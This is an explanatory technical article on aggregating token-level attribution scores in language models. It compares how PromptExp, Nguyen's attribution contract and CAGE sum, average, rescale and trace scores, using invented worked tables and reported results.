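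Methods that fit a linear model can also satisfy the condition. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove sentences or reasoning steps from a text and fit a linear model to the resulting log-probabilities of later steps. Ordinary least squares is linear in the values it fits, so if the set of removals is the same, the coefficients for two quantities add up to the coefficients for their sum. Their method, AttriCoT, can also penalise the size of the coefficients, which shrinks weak ones to zero and breaks the equality.

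### Scores that do not add up

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the drops in the token probabilities do not add up to the drop in the answer's probability. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so its own probability is 0.72. Covering prompt token A lowers the token probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, and the answer's to 0.12. The token probabilities fall by 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 1.0, but the answer's falls by only 0.60. Drops in log probability do add up. The token probabilities fall by factors of 3 and 2 and the answer's by a factor of 6, and log 3 plus log 2 equals log 6.

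Adding up token-level losses can also rank prompt tokens incorrectly. Suppose that covering prompt token B lowers the first probability from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. B's token-level losses add up to 0.89, less than A's 1.0, yet the answer's probability drops to 0.008, a loss of 0.712 against A's 0.60. Captum lets users of perturbation methods choose probabilities instead of log-probabilities. It then computes the sequence score from the probability of the entire answer, so the score correctly measures the change in that probability but no longer equals the sum of the token scores. The score can also be very small. If each token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014, and covering a prompt token cannot lower it by more than that.

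*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains the logit of each generated token with AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through a transformer, and averages each prompt token's scores over the generation steps. For a linear method, the summed scores would explain the sum of the logits, which is not the log-probability of the answer because the softmax also depends on the logits of the tokens the model did not choose. A prompt token that raised every logit in the vocabulary by 2 would leave the probabilities unchanged but would still receive a large score.

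Scores that add up can stop doing so after further processing. Taking magnitudes has this effect, as the row for "not" in the invented table showed. Adding the norms that Inseq computes by default has the same problem, because two gradients that point in opposite directions cancel in the gradient for the whole answer, but their norms do not. Dividing each column by its total gives the columns different units, so a sum of the resulting shares is not the score of any log-probability.

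### Long answers dilute strong links

Even a correct sum can hide information the reader wants. Suppose the invented answer continues for another sixteen tokens, and that on each one "France" scores 0 and the full stop scores 0.30.

| Invented scores | Sum over 4 tokens | Mean over 4 | Sum over 20 tokens | Mean over 20 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "." | 1.20 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
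| "France" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The mean for "France" falls from 0.25 to 0.05, although its link with the first output token is as strong as before. If "the" keeps its score of 0.10, "France" drops below it once the answer has more than ten tokens.

Changing from the mean to the sum does not help. Within one answer, the mean divides every total by the same number of output tokens, so both give the same ranking. In the longer answer, the sum for "France" stays at 1.00, while the full stop's sum grows from 1.20 to 6.00. With either method, the full stop's score rises from 1.2 to 6 times that of "France". The choice matters only for comparisons across answers. A tool that shows every token with a mean above 0.10 would show "France" for the short answer but not the long one. With a cut-off on the sum, it would show more punctuation as answers get longer.

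"France" correctly ranks low because the full stop had more effect on the probability of this exact wording. If the scores are exact, covering the full stop makes the 20-token answer about 400 times less likely, while covering "France" makes it 2.7 times less likely. A reader who wants to know where the answer's key word came from should explain the log-probability of that word alone, which puts "France" first with 0.90.

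Wei and colleagues work with units, such as reasoning steps, whose lengths differ. They divide the sum of a step's token log-probabilities by its number of tokens, so that a long step does not get larger scores for its length alone. If the user then averages over steps, each step counts equally, whatever its length. With the first four output tokens as one step and the other sixteen as another, "France" averages 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second, or 0.125 overall. Its average over all twenty tokens is 0.05, so this choice of step boundary more than doubles its score.

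In removal tests, AttriCoT's rankings of earlier steps did better than those of Thought Anchors, a rival method, in almost every combination of four models and five datasets. These results are not evidence for dividing by length, because the tests rank the earlier steps separately for each later step, and dividing all of a later step's scores by the same number does not change the ranking.

Dilution may also affect comparisons between texts of different lengths. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses Captum to explain the sequence log-probability of a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and of the explanation it writes afterwards, which can run to 400 tokens. It then measures how well the two rankings of prompt tokens agree. With Integrated Gradients and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rank correlation on one set of commonsense questions is 0.42. Some of the disagreement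 presumably reflects the model using different prompt words for the answer and the explanation. Some may come from length, because prompt tokens with small scores on many output tokens tend to rank higher for a long explanation than for a short answer.

### PromptExp's weights

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, combine the scores of selected output tokens and can give some of them more weight than others. Their framework runs Integrated Gradients at each generation step, discards the scores of the generated prefix and rescales the prompt tokens' scores so that they add up to one. The importance of prompt token *i* is then

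$$\mathrm{imp}(p_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k \cdot \mathrm{normalised}(m_{ik})$$

where *m*ᵢₖ is the token's score at step *k*, *w*ₖ is the weight of that step and *M* is the number of steps used, five by default. Dong and colleagues offer two versions:

- With equal weights, *M* steps spaced evenly through the answer each count for 1/*M*. For an answer of 13 tokens, the steps are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13.
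- With confidence weights, the *M* steps at which the model gave its chosen token the highest probability count in proportion to that probability.

They justify confidence weights by arguing that a model that is more confident in an output token has probably understood the prompt better. Using only a few steps also saves computation, which grows with *M*.

The rescaling already changes what the scores mean. In PromptExp's example, the prompt is "info about US basketball team", and the model's answer begins "referred to as". At the second step, "info" scores 0.16 and the generated prefix scores 0.14, so the rescaled score for "info" is 0.16 / 0.86, or 0.19. At the third step, the original score for "info" falls to 0.14, but its rescaled score rises to 0.21 because the prefix's score has risen to 0.33.

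This matters more if a model's reliance on the prompt varies during an answer, as Wei and colleagues found in reasoning models. The relative importance of the input started high and fell until somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the output. It then rose to a peak in the second half, which they interpret as the model checking its answer against the question. PromptExp removes this variation because it gives the prompt the same total at every step.

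Confidence weights can make the problem worse. After writing "United", a model may give "States" a probability close to one regardless of the prompt. Covering prompt tokens then changes that probability very little, so all their scores are close to zero. Rescaling enlarges these scores until they add up to one, and the high probability of "States" gives them a large weight. The steps that depend least on the prompt can therefore contribute the most to the explanation. Confidence weights make more sense when the prompt is the reason for the high probability, for instance when it contains the answer to a question.

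The invented table shows how much the weights can change a ranking. Suppose the model gave the four output tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, so it was least sure of the one that depends on "France". The shares below use magnitudes and are divided by the sum of the weights, so each row adds up to one, apart from rounding.

| Rule | "." | "France" | "not" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
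| Mean magnitude, not rescaled | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Shares, equal weights | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Shares, confidence weights | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Shares, three most confident steps | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Weighting the scores by confidence moves "France" to last place, just below "the". Leaving out the least confident step removes the strong link to "France". If the first output token had had a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.40, the weighting would have favoured "France".

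### What PromptExp's experiments measured

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model labelled sentences as positive or negative. They replaced the highest-scoring words with random words and counted how often the label flipped, then did the same with the lowest-scoring words. If an explanation is good, the label should flip often in the first case and rarely in the second. In another task, they added the suffix "Give a short answer" to a prompt and correlated the highest score in the suffix with the change in output length. For comparison, they did the same with the highest score in the rest of the prompt.

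| Method (Llama 2) | Flips, top words | Flips, bottom words | Correlation, suffix | Correlation, rest of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weights | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Masking, similarity of outputs | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Masking, log-probabilities | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Confidence weights beat equal weights on every measure, and by a clear margin on the flips. But the two versions also use different steps, so the comparison does not show that the weights caused the gain. The choice of steps may explain it, because using more than five steps improved the equal-weight version but left the confidence version about the same. The prompt asked for a one-word label, so extra steps could only have helped if the model often kept writing after it. In that case, five evenly spaced steps may have missed part of the label,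 while the most confident steps may have included it.

The best method overall masks one prompt token, lets the model write a new answer and measures how much the meaning of the answer has changed. It doesn't combine token scores. The team used this method in its user study, in which ten developers judged the explanations reasonable and accurate in 42 of 50 cases. The ratings therefore don't measure how well either weighting scheme works.

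The log-probability method averages the drop in log-probability after masking over the original output tokens, which is similar to taking the mean of a row of occlusion scores. However, the model generates a new answer after each masking. Once the wording diverges, the two log-probabilities are conditioned on different prefixes, so the derivation for adding scores no longer applies.

A second fault is the way the method handles missing values. If the new answer is shorter, or if an interface shows only the 20 most likely tokens and the original token is not among them, the method sets the missing log-probability to zero, which means certainty. Suppose the original token had a probability of 0.90 and fell out of the top 20 after masking. Its new probability can be at most 1/21, so the true drop in log-probability is at least 2.9 nats, but the formula records a drop of −0.1. The prompt tokens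 that matter most could thus receive the lowest scores. On GPT-3.5, where the researchers could see only 20 tokens, the method's suffix correlation was −0.06, and they attributed its poor results on that model to the limited access.

### Should each output token count equally?

A serious argument for rescaling the columns is that the scores of different output words are not inherently comparable. Wu and colleagues give this warning about averaging over output words, which they describe as the simplest way to combine scores. They rely on Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023). *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* observed that function words in the output, such as "the" and "is", often have disproportionately larger scores than nouns and verbs. Because an answer contains many function words, a plain average could mostly explain its grammar.

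Rescaling the columns does not always help the content words. In the invented table, dividing magnitudes by column totals lowers "France" from 0.25 to 0.14 but the full stop only from 0.30 to 0.27. "France" has its strong link in the column with the largest total (1.90, against 1.00 or less in the others), so the division reduces that score the most.

Whether to rescale depends on why the columns differ in size. Occlusion scores for log-probabilities share a unit, since a drop of 0.9 nats makes any output token about 2.5 times less likely. Dividing by the column total discards the size of these drops. The survey's case studies use gradients multiplied by embeddings, which are local slopes and need not match any measured change, so a large column may reflect a steep slope rather than strong dependence on the prompt. Occluding the highest-scoring prompt tokens would show whether function words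 in the output lose more log-probability than content words.

In the survey's case studies, Wu and colleagues rescale each column so that its highest score is 10 and set every score of 2 or less to zero, which also removes all negative scores. They then divide the sum of a prompt token's remaining scores by the 5-norm of those scores (the fifth root of the sum of their fifth powers). This "density" measures how widely a token's influence is spread, so it dilutes strong links further. A token with a single remaining score gets 1, however strong the link, while a token with equal scores on four output tokens gets about 3. On the invented table, density ranks the full stop first and "France" last, behind "the".

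The density scores were useful in one case study, where a classifier classified a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions as correct or incorrect. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.1 when given the sentences with the highest density scores, compared with 56.9 for the full paragraph and 67.6 for sentences chosen by people. The method can evidently find relevant sentences, but the comparison does not include unscaled scores, so it does not test whether rescaling helps.

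Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, argue for summing scores without rescaling them. They take the magnitude of each score and add the magnitudes over the tokens of the answer, then over the pieces of each prompt word. They give the model the five highest-ranked words so that it can revise its explanation. They use magnitudes because a word with strong negative influence is also important, and because signed scores could cancel out. They sum "rather than average" to capture a token's total influence, although averaging would select the same five words because it would divide every total by the same number. Restricting the sum to the answer matters more, because it keeps any surrounding text from diluting the scores.

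Their experiments inserted a word that changed the model's answer and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention that word. Across three datasets and four models, the rate of unfaithful explanations fell from 54.8 per cent for the first explanations to 36.3 per cent after three rounds of revision using words chosen by Integrated Gradients. The rate was 36.0 per cent with words chosen by attention weights and 37.2 per cent when the model was asked which words were important. These three results are within about a percentage point of each other even though the words were chosen in very different ways, so the test is unlikely to detect whether summed magnitudes choose better words than signed or rescaled scores.

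## Which tokens may receive credit: the Attribution Contract experiments

Every total and average depends on which tokens have rows in the score table. Inseq can include the generated prefix, Captum leaves it out, and PromptExp computes scores for it and then discards them. Nguyen's May 2026 paper, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats this choice as part of the question an explanation answers and measures how much the rankings change when the choice changes.

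Because generated tokens also serve as input, "which input tokens mattered?" can mean several things. Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attribution scores should state a contract with five parts:

- the score, meaning the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation, for instance the generated prefix
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole answer
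- the generation process (most models write from left to right, but diffusion models refine an entire text over several rounds)
- the eligible features, meaning the tokens that may receive credit.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into French and has already written "Le chien est". If any earlier token may receive credit for the next word, "noir", much of that credit can go to the French words, which require a masculine adjective at that point. If only the English words are eligible, the credit goes to "black". Both explanations can be correct because they answer different questions.

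Three of Nguyen's contracts cover most of the tools described so far. Each needs its own removal test:

| Contract | Quantity to explain | Eligible tokens | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of one output token | Prompt and generated prefix | Remove tokens from either |
| Prompt-conditioned token | Log-probability of one output token | Prompt | Remove prompt tokens and keep the prefix |
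| Span-level prompt | Log-probability of the whole answer | Prompt | Remove prompt tokens and score the original answer again |

PromptExp's log-probability method fits none of these rows because its test lets the model write a new answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* belongs in the last row. Nguyen places Inseq and Captum mostly in the first row, but Captum seems to belong in the middle row because its token scores cover only the prompt.

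### How much credit the model's own words receive

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Besides the question, each input contained a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and chat-template tokens, which mark where each turn of the conversation begins and ends.

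The first column below shows Nguyen's split of the score magnitudes when every earlier token was eligible. The other two columns show the same figures rescaled after deleting rows.

| Input tokens | All eligible | Without prefix | Without prefix and template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% | 51% | – |
| Generated prefix | 29% | – | – |
| Question | 25% | 35% | 71% |
| System prompt | 10% | 14% | 29% |

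The question's share rises from 25 to 71 per cent even though the model, the answer and the underlying scores stay the same. Anyone who reports only one of these percentages should say which rows they counted.

The generated prefix receives a lot of credit relative to its length. In a 16-token answer, an output token has on average only 7.5 generated tokens before it. The prefix's share of credit may well be larger in long answers, where the prefix can outgrow the prompt, but we can't tell from answers this short.

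These are shares of magnitude, so 29 per cent does not mean that the prefix supplied 29 per cent of the answer's log-probability.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit on generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. Suppose a developer wants to know which instruction made a model refuse a request, and the explanation assigns most of the credit for "cannot" to the "I" that the model wrote just before it. This gives the developer some information about English word order but very little about which instruction caused the refusal.

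The fallacy is harder to spot after aggregation, because a column mean doesn't show which tokens received the credit. An output token that completes a set phrase can have a high mean because of the words just before it, and a reader may mistake it for the part of the answer that depends most on the prompt.

Researchers in machine translation had already separated the two kinds of credit. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) computes one total for the source sentence and another for the words already translated. The model used the source more when it continued its own translation than when it continued the reference translation. The split therefore depends partly on whether the model wrote the earlier words itself, so it may differ between a supplied answer and one the model generated.

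### Why the first token can score so highly

Much of the chat template's 36 per cent fell on the first token of the input. A plausible cause is that this token is an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention although it carries little meaning.

The weights of an attention head add up to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common account in which a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, so the surplus goes to an uninformative token, called an attention sink. The survey reports that in widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98 per cent of heads. Mixture-of-experts models have attention sinks too.

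An attention head can put nearly all its weight on the first token and pass on almost nothing from it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise to the first token, a start-of-text marker. A head multiplies each token's "value" vector by its attention weight before passing it on, and the marker's value vector was the smallest in their example. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found unusually small value vectors for the first token. Attention weights alone would therefore overstate how much information comes from that token.

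Integrated Gradients can also give the first token a high score because the model may not work properly without it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start marker always in first position and then removed the marker. The loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) rose from 2.69 to 7.56 nats, so the correct token became about 130 times less likely on geometric average. If the baseline blanks out such a marker, the path to the real input restores it, and completeness requires some token to receive credit for the recovery.

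A high score for the first token can therefore be faithful but of little use. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain layer, the first token's internal state points in almost the same direction for every input. (It attributes sinks to this collapse and disputes that softmax causes them.) The model may need the token to write fluent text at all, but a token that is the same in every prompt can't explain why two questions got different answers.

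It can also distort an average over all input tokens. Here are invented magnitudes for two output tokens, each with 50 input tokens:

| | First token | Each of 10 question tokens | Each of 39 other tokens | Mean over all 50 | Mean without the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output token A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.036** | 0.018 |
| Output token B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.034 | **0.028** |

Output token B has twice as much attribution to the question as A, but the mean over all input tokens ranks A higher. Dividing each column by its total doesn't fix this, because the first token would then receive half of A's credit, reducing every other token's share.

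A large score can also make smaller ones hard to see in a heatmap. Captum sets the ends of its colour scale at the largest magnitude in the table, so if that were 0.90, a question token with a score of 0.05 would look almost white. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial sets the software to skip the start-of-text marker, which keeps that token out of both the table and the colour scale.

Skipping a marker helps only if the sink is on the marker. In the OLMo models, which were trained without a start token, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that the first input token still often becomes a sink, even when the input's words are in random order. If a prompt opens with an ordinary word, that word may therefore get a high score because of its position. Users can check by putting a neutral token in front of the prompt and seeing whether the high score moves to it.

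### Deleting the prefix or holding it fixed

Excluding the generated prefix changed Nguyen's rankings considerably. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, and the top-five overlap was 0.56, or roughly three tokens in five. Some turnover in the top five is unavoidable because the exclusion removes generated tokens from the list.

One way to exclude the prefix is to delete its rows from a finished table, which leaves the remaining tokens in the same order. The other is to recalculate the scores with the prefix held fixed, which can change that order.

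Suppose the log-probability of an output token is *AG* + 0.6*B*, where *A* and *B* stand for prompt tokens and *G* for a generated one. Each is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real input. Integrated Gradients splits the credit for *AG* equally between *A* and *G* when it moves all three from 0 to 1 together. If *G* is held at 1 instead, *A* gets all the credit for *AG*.

| Prompt token | Prefix row deleted | Prefix held fixed |
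|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| *B* | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| *Total* | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The two procedures rank the prompt tokens in opposite orders. The total of 1.6 is the change a user would measure by blanking out the prompt and keeping the prefix. The total of 1.1 does not correspond to any such measurement, so the completeness check also cannot be used after deleting rows.

Holding the prefix fixed can also lower a score. If the prompt and the prefix both name a city, and either mention alone is enough to produce the next word, the joint calculation gives each mention half the credit. With the prefix fixed, the mention in the prompt gets zero because the one in the prefix is already enough.

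Occlusion avoids this discrepancy. It leaves the prefix in place when it covers a prompt token, so the prompt token's score is the same whether or not the table has rows for the prefix. Captum's version of Integrated Gradients should avoid it too, because the code appends the real answer tokens to both the prompt and the baseline. The prefix then stays constant, so the prefix scores that Captum discards should be zero.

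Fixing the prefix leaves out indirect influence. In the translation, "dog" led to "chien", which favoured the masculine "noir" over "noire". A calculation that fixes "chien" misses this effect of "dog". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces such indirect influence back through the generated text.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

Even with the same eligible tokens, the choice among these three scores matters, as Nguyen's rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 showed.

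An explanation of a token's logit leaves out how the input affects competing tokens. Suppose that in the question "What is the capital of France?", "capital" raises the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" by 3 each, while "France" raises only that of "Paris", by 2. An explanation of the logit of "Paris" ranks "capital" first. If those three cities share nearly all the probability, "capital" does almost nothing to make "Paris" more likely than the other candidates, so an explanation of the log-probability ranks "France" first.

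Researchers who explain image classifiers have debated the same choice. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the relationship for Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights regions of an image:

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

Here *E*ᵖᵒˢᵗ is the heatmap for the probability of class *c*, *E*ᵖʳᵉ is a heatmap for a logit, and *p*ᵏ is the probability of a rival class *k*. *E*ᵖᵒˢᵗ compares class *c* with each rival, giving more weight to likelier rivals. A region that supports every class equally has a value of zero in *E*ᵖᵒˢᵗ.

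The plain gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by *p*ᶜ. Since *p*ᶜ is the same for every input token, the two gradients must rank the tokens identically. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports preliminary tests on images in which explaining the log-probability and explaining the probability gave noticeably different results in only a few cases.

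Integrated Gradients is different because it averages slopes along a path on which *p*ᶜ changes. Suppose one prompt token has its effect early on the path, where the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and another has its effect later, where it rises from 0.01 to 0.90. Their scores are 4.6 and 4.5 in log-probability, but about 0.01 and 0.89 in probability. Explaining log-probabilities lets the scores add up over an answer, but the resulting ranking may not hold for the other two quantities.

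### How far the results reach

Nguyen's percentages come from one attribution method, short answers and mainly one model, so another set-up could give a very different split. To test that method and others, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combined an irrelevant story with a passage containing the answer, then subtracted the story's credit from the passage's. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 across the four models. The size of these figures is hard to interpret, because the paper's own method reaches 5.10 on the same measure, which, as the paper defines it, should not exceed 1 for non-negative attribution scores. The negative sign still counts against Integrated Gradients, because it means the story received more credit than the passage.

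Integrated Gradients can also miss changes in the output of mixture-of-experts models, because the router can suddenly switch a token to other experts as the embeddings move along the path, making the output jump. If a function stays at 0 for half the path and then jumps to 1, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the method can miss the whole change however many steps the software takes. On a mixture-of-experts model, Nguyen found a large gap between the total of the scores and the measured change when the software recomputed the routing along the path. Keeping the original routing made the gap substantially smaller. On a masked-diffusion model, by contrast, the gap shrank as the number of steps increased.

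The rankings still contain some information. Nguyen compared them with random orderings in two removal tests. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked input tokens first, the rankings did better than random orderings for 91 per cent of the explained output tokens. In the insertion test, which starts from an emptied input and restores the highest-ranked tokens first, they did better for 78 per cent. An uninformative ranking would be expected to do better about half the time.

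Random orderings are easy to beat, though, particularly if the test may remove the first token. If a model breaks down without its attention sink, any ranking that puts the sink near the top will score well on a deletion test, even if it orders the question's words at random. A harder test would keep the template and the prefix and compare the ranking of the question's tokens with random orderings of those same tokens.

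## Averaging tokens into sentences: CAGE attribution graphs

Nguyen's test answers had at most 16 tokens, but a model that reasons before answering can write thousands, which makes the table of token scores far too large to read. In December 2025, Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz proposed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which averages token scores into links between sentences. Their paper, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also covers influence that reaches the answer indirectly, through the reasoning in between.

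### Averaging blocks of the score table

CAGE can use almost any attribution method as its base. If the method scores tokens, the conversion to sentences takes four steps:

1. Score each generated token against all the tokens before it.
2. Split the prompt and the generated text at line breaks, then into sentences.
3. Assign each token to the sentence that contains it.
4. For each generated sentence and each sentence before it, average the scores of all the token pairs that connect the two.

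Two ten-token sentences form a block of 100 token pairs. The table compares two invented blocks of this size. In the first, a single strong link connects the sentences, as when the model copies a number from the prompt. In the second, every pair has the same weak score.

| Block of 10 × 10 token pairs | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at 0.8, the rest at 0 | 0.008 | 0.8 | **0.8** |
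| Every pair at 0.02 | **0.02** | **2.0** | 0.02 |

The mean ranks the uniformly weak block first, with 2.5 times the score of the other block. The sum gives the same ranking because the blocks are the same size. Only the maximum ranks the block with the strong link first, with 40 times the score of the weak block.

With the mean, the effect of a strong link between two tokens also depends on sentence length. If the source sentence had three tokens instead of ten, the block containing the 0.8 pair would average 0.027, which is higher than the weak block's average. A user who wants to find the sentence a number was copied from would therefore do better with the maximum.

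As with word pieces, the sum tends to be higher for longer units. If the source sentence in the weak block had 20 tokens, its sum would double to 4.0, while its mean and maximum would stay at 0.02. The larger sum may be justified, since 20 tokens can contribute more than ten. The maximum also tends to be slightly higher for long sentences, because more token pairs give more chances of a stray high score.

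CAGE later divides the scores for each generated sentence by their total. This cancels the effect of the generated sentence's length, since the mean divides all of its blocks by that length, but it does not cancel the effect of the source sentence's length.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel within a block, as they do along a row. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* measures both the overall magnitude of each segment's token-level Integrated Gradients scores and the consistency of their direction, rather than taking a single mean.

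### Following influence through the reasoning

Suppose a prompt has three sentences and a model writes three more, the last of which is its answer. Each cell below shows an invented average score and, after the arrow, the weight CAGE would derive from it.

| Source sentence | G1: "Mia starts with 36 eggs." | G2: "She has 30 left." | G3: "The answer is 30." |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: "A box holds 12 eggs." | 0.30 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
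| P2: "Mia buys three boxes." | 0.30 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| P3: "She drops six eggs." | −0.10 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.4 | 0.05 → 0.1 |
| G1 | – | 0.30 → 0.6 | 0.05 → 0.1 |
| G2 | – | – | 0.40 → 0.8 |

To get the weights, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each column by its total. In the resulting graph, each node is a sentence, links run only from earlier sentences to later generated ones, and the weights of the links into each generated sentence add up to 1.

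A summary of only the direct links to G3 would leave out the rows for G1 and G2. P3 would then be the only prompt sentence with any credit, although the model could not have reached 30 without P1 and P2.

CAGE instead multiplies the weights along each path from a prompt sentence to the answer, then adds the products. P1 reaches G3 by two paths. The path through G1 alone contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the path through G1 and then G2 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so P1 receives 0.29. P2 also receives 0.29. P3 receives 0.10 directly and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 through G2, for a total of 0.42. The three shares add up to 1.

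If *A* is the matrix of weights, with one row per generated sentence as in the paper, CAGE computes all these totals at once:

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The first term holds the direct links, the second holds the paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. To explain an answer of several sentences, the user adds up the rows of *Y* for those sentences. The paper also gives a sum for a single token, but taken literally, it stops after one intermediate step. It would give P1 only 0.05, so the matrix formula is safer to implement.

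### What the constraints leave out

Walker and Ewetz remove negative scores because the product of negative weights along a path can change sign at every step. They scale the weights to sum to 1 because unscaled products can grow very large. They describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a representation of the model's internal computation.

The constraints discard some information. If the prompt says "Do not mention the price" and this makes a sentence about the price less likely, CAGE drops that negative link. Like PromptExp's rescaling, CAGE also gives the prompt a total credit of 1, even when the model wrote an answer mostly from what it learned in training. The shares therefore don't measure how much the answer depended on the prompt.

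Averaging before following the paths can also connect sentences that no chain of token links connects. Suppose G1 also mentioned Monday, which the model took from a fourth prompt sentence, and half of G1's incoming weight came from that sentence. If G2 used only the number 36, no chain of token links would connect the Monday sentence to the answer. The sentence graph would still give the Monday sentence half of the credit that passes through G1.

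In one of the paper's examples, the model lists three facts from its prompt, and the user asks for an explanation of the second and third. CAGE also assigns credit to the prompt sentence behind the first fact. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. That is possible, but any positive link from the first listed fact to a later one would produce the same credit, whatever its cause. One could test their interpretation directly by deleting the first fact from the generated prefix and checking whether the model generates it again.

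### CAGE's results

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets:

- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and asks it to list some of them. The target output has three, of which CAGE explains two.
- Math contains word problems with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real sentences.
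- MorehopQA asks questions that require the model to find several facts and then reason from them.

The CAGE paper compares CAGE with a summary that uses only direct links to the prompt, for each of five base methods. Two of the methods, Integrated Gradients and a variant that multiplies its scores by attention weights, produce token scores, which the paper averages into sentence scores. The other three replace whole sentences and measure the effect. Perturbation and Context Length Probing overwrite a sentence with end-of-text markers, while ReAGent replaces it with another model's predictions.

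The table below shows results for Qwen 3 8B, with the direct summary before each arrow and CAGE after it. The removal test masks whole prompt sentences, and lower scores are better. The last column shows coverage, where higher is better.

| Base method | MorehopQA | Math | Facts | Coverage, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.204 → 0.196 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
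| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.223 → 0.218 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Context Length Probing | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.161 → 0.158 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.202 → 0.149 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Perturbation | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.195 → 0.154 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

CAGE did better in all 120 removal-test comparisons, which cover four models, three datasets, five base methods and two related measures. The average improvement was 16 per cent on Math and 11 per cent on the other two datasets. This consistency is good evidence that the graph improves the ranking, although many of the gains are small.

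The abstract's larger figure is an average gain of 40 per cent in coverage. Coverage is the fraction of relevant prompt sentences whose share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With three relevant sentences, the limits are 0.17 and 0.50. In the egg example, CAGE's shares of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 are all within these limits, so its coverage is 1. The direct summary gives all the credit to P3, which puts P3 above the upper limit, so its coverage is 0 even though P3 is relevant.

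Explanations that spread credit evenly score well on coverage, whether or not they are informative. In the paper's illustrated Math problem, relevant and unrelated sentences alternate. With three relevant sentences and two unrelated ones, giving every sentence the same score of 0.20 would achieve perfect coverage. Some of CAGE's gain could therefore come from spreading credit more widely.

The gain in coverage also differs by base method. Averaged over the four models, it is about 6 per cent for the two methods that average token scores and 63 per cent for the three that replace whole sentences. Averaging may partly explain this, but the methods also obtain their scores differently, so these results cannot isolate the effect of averaging.

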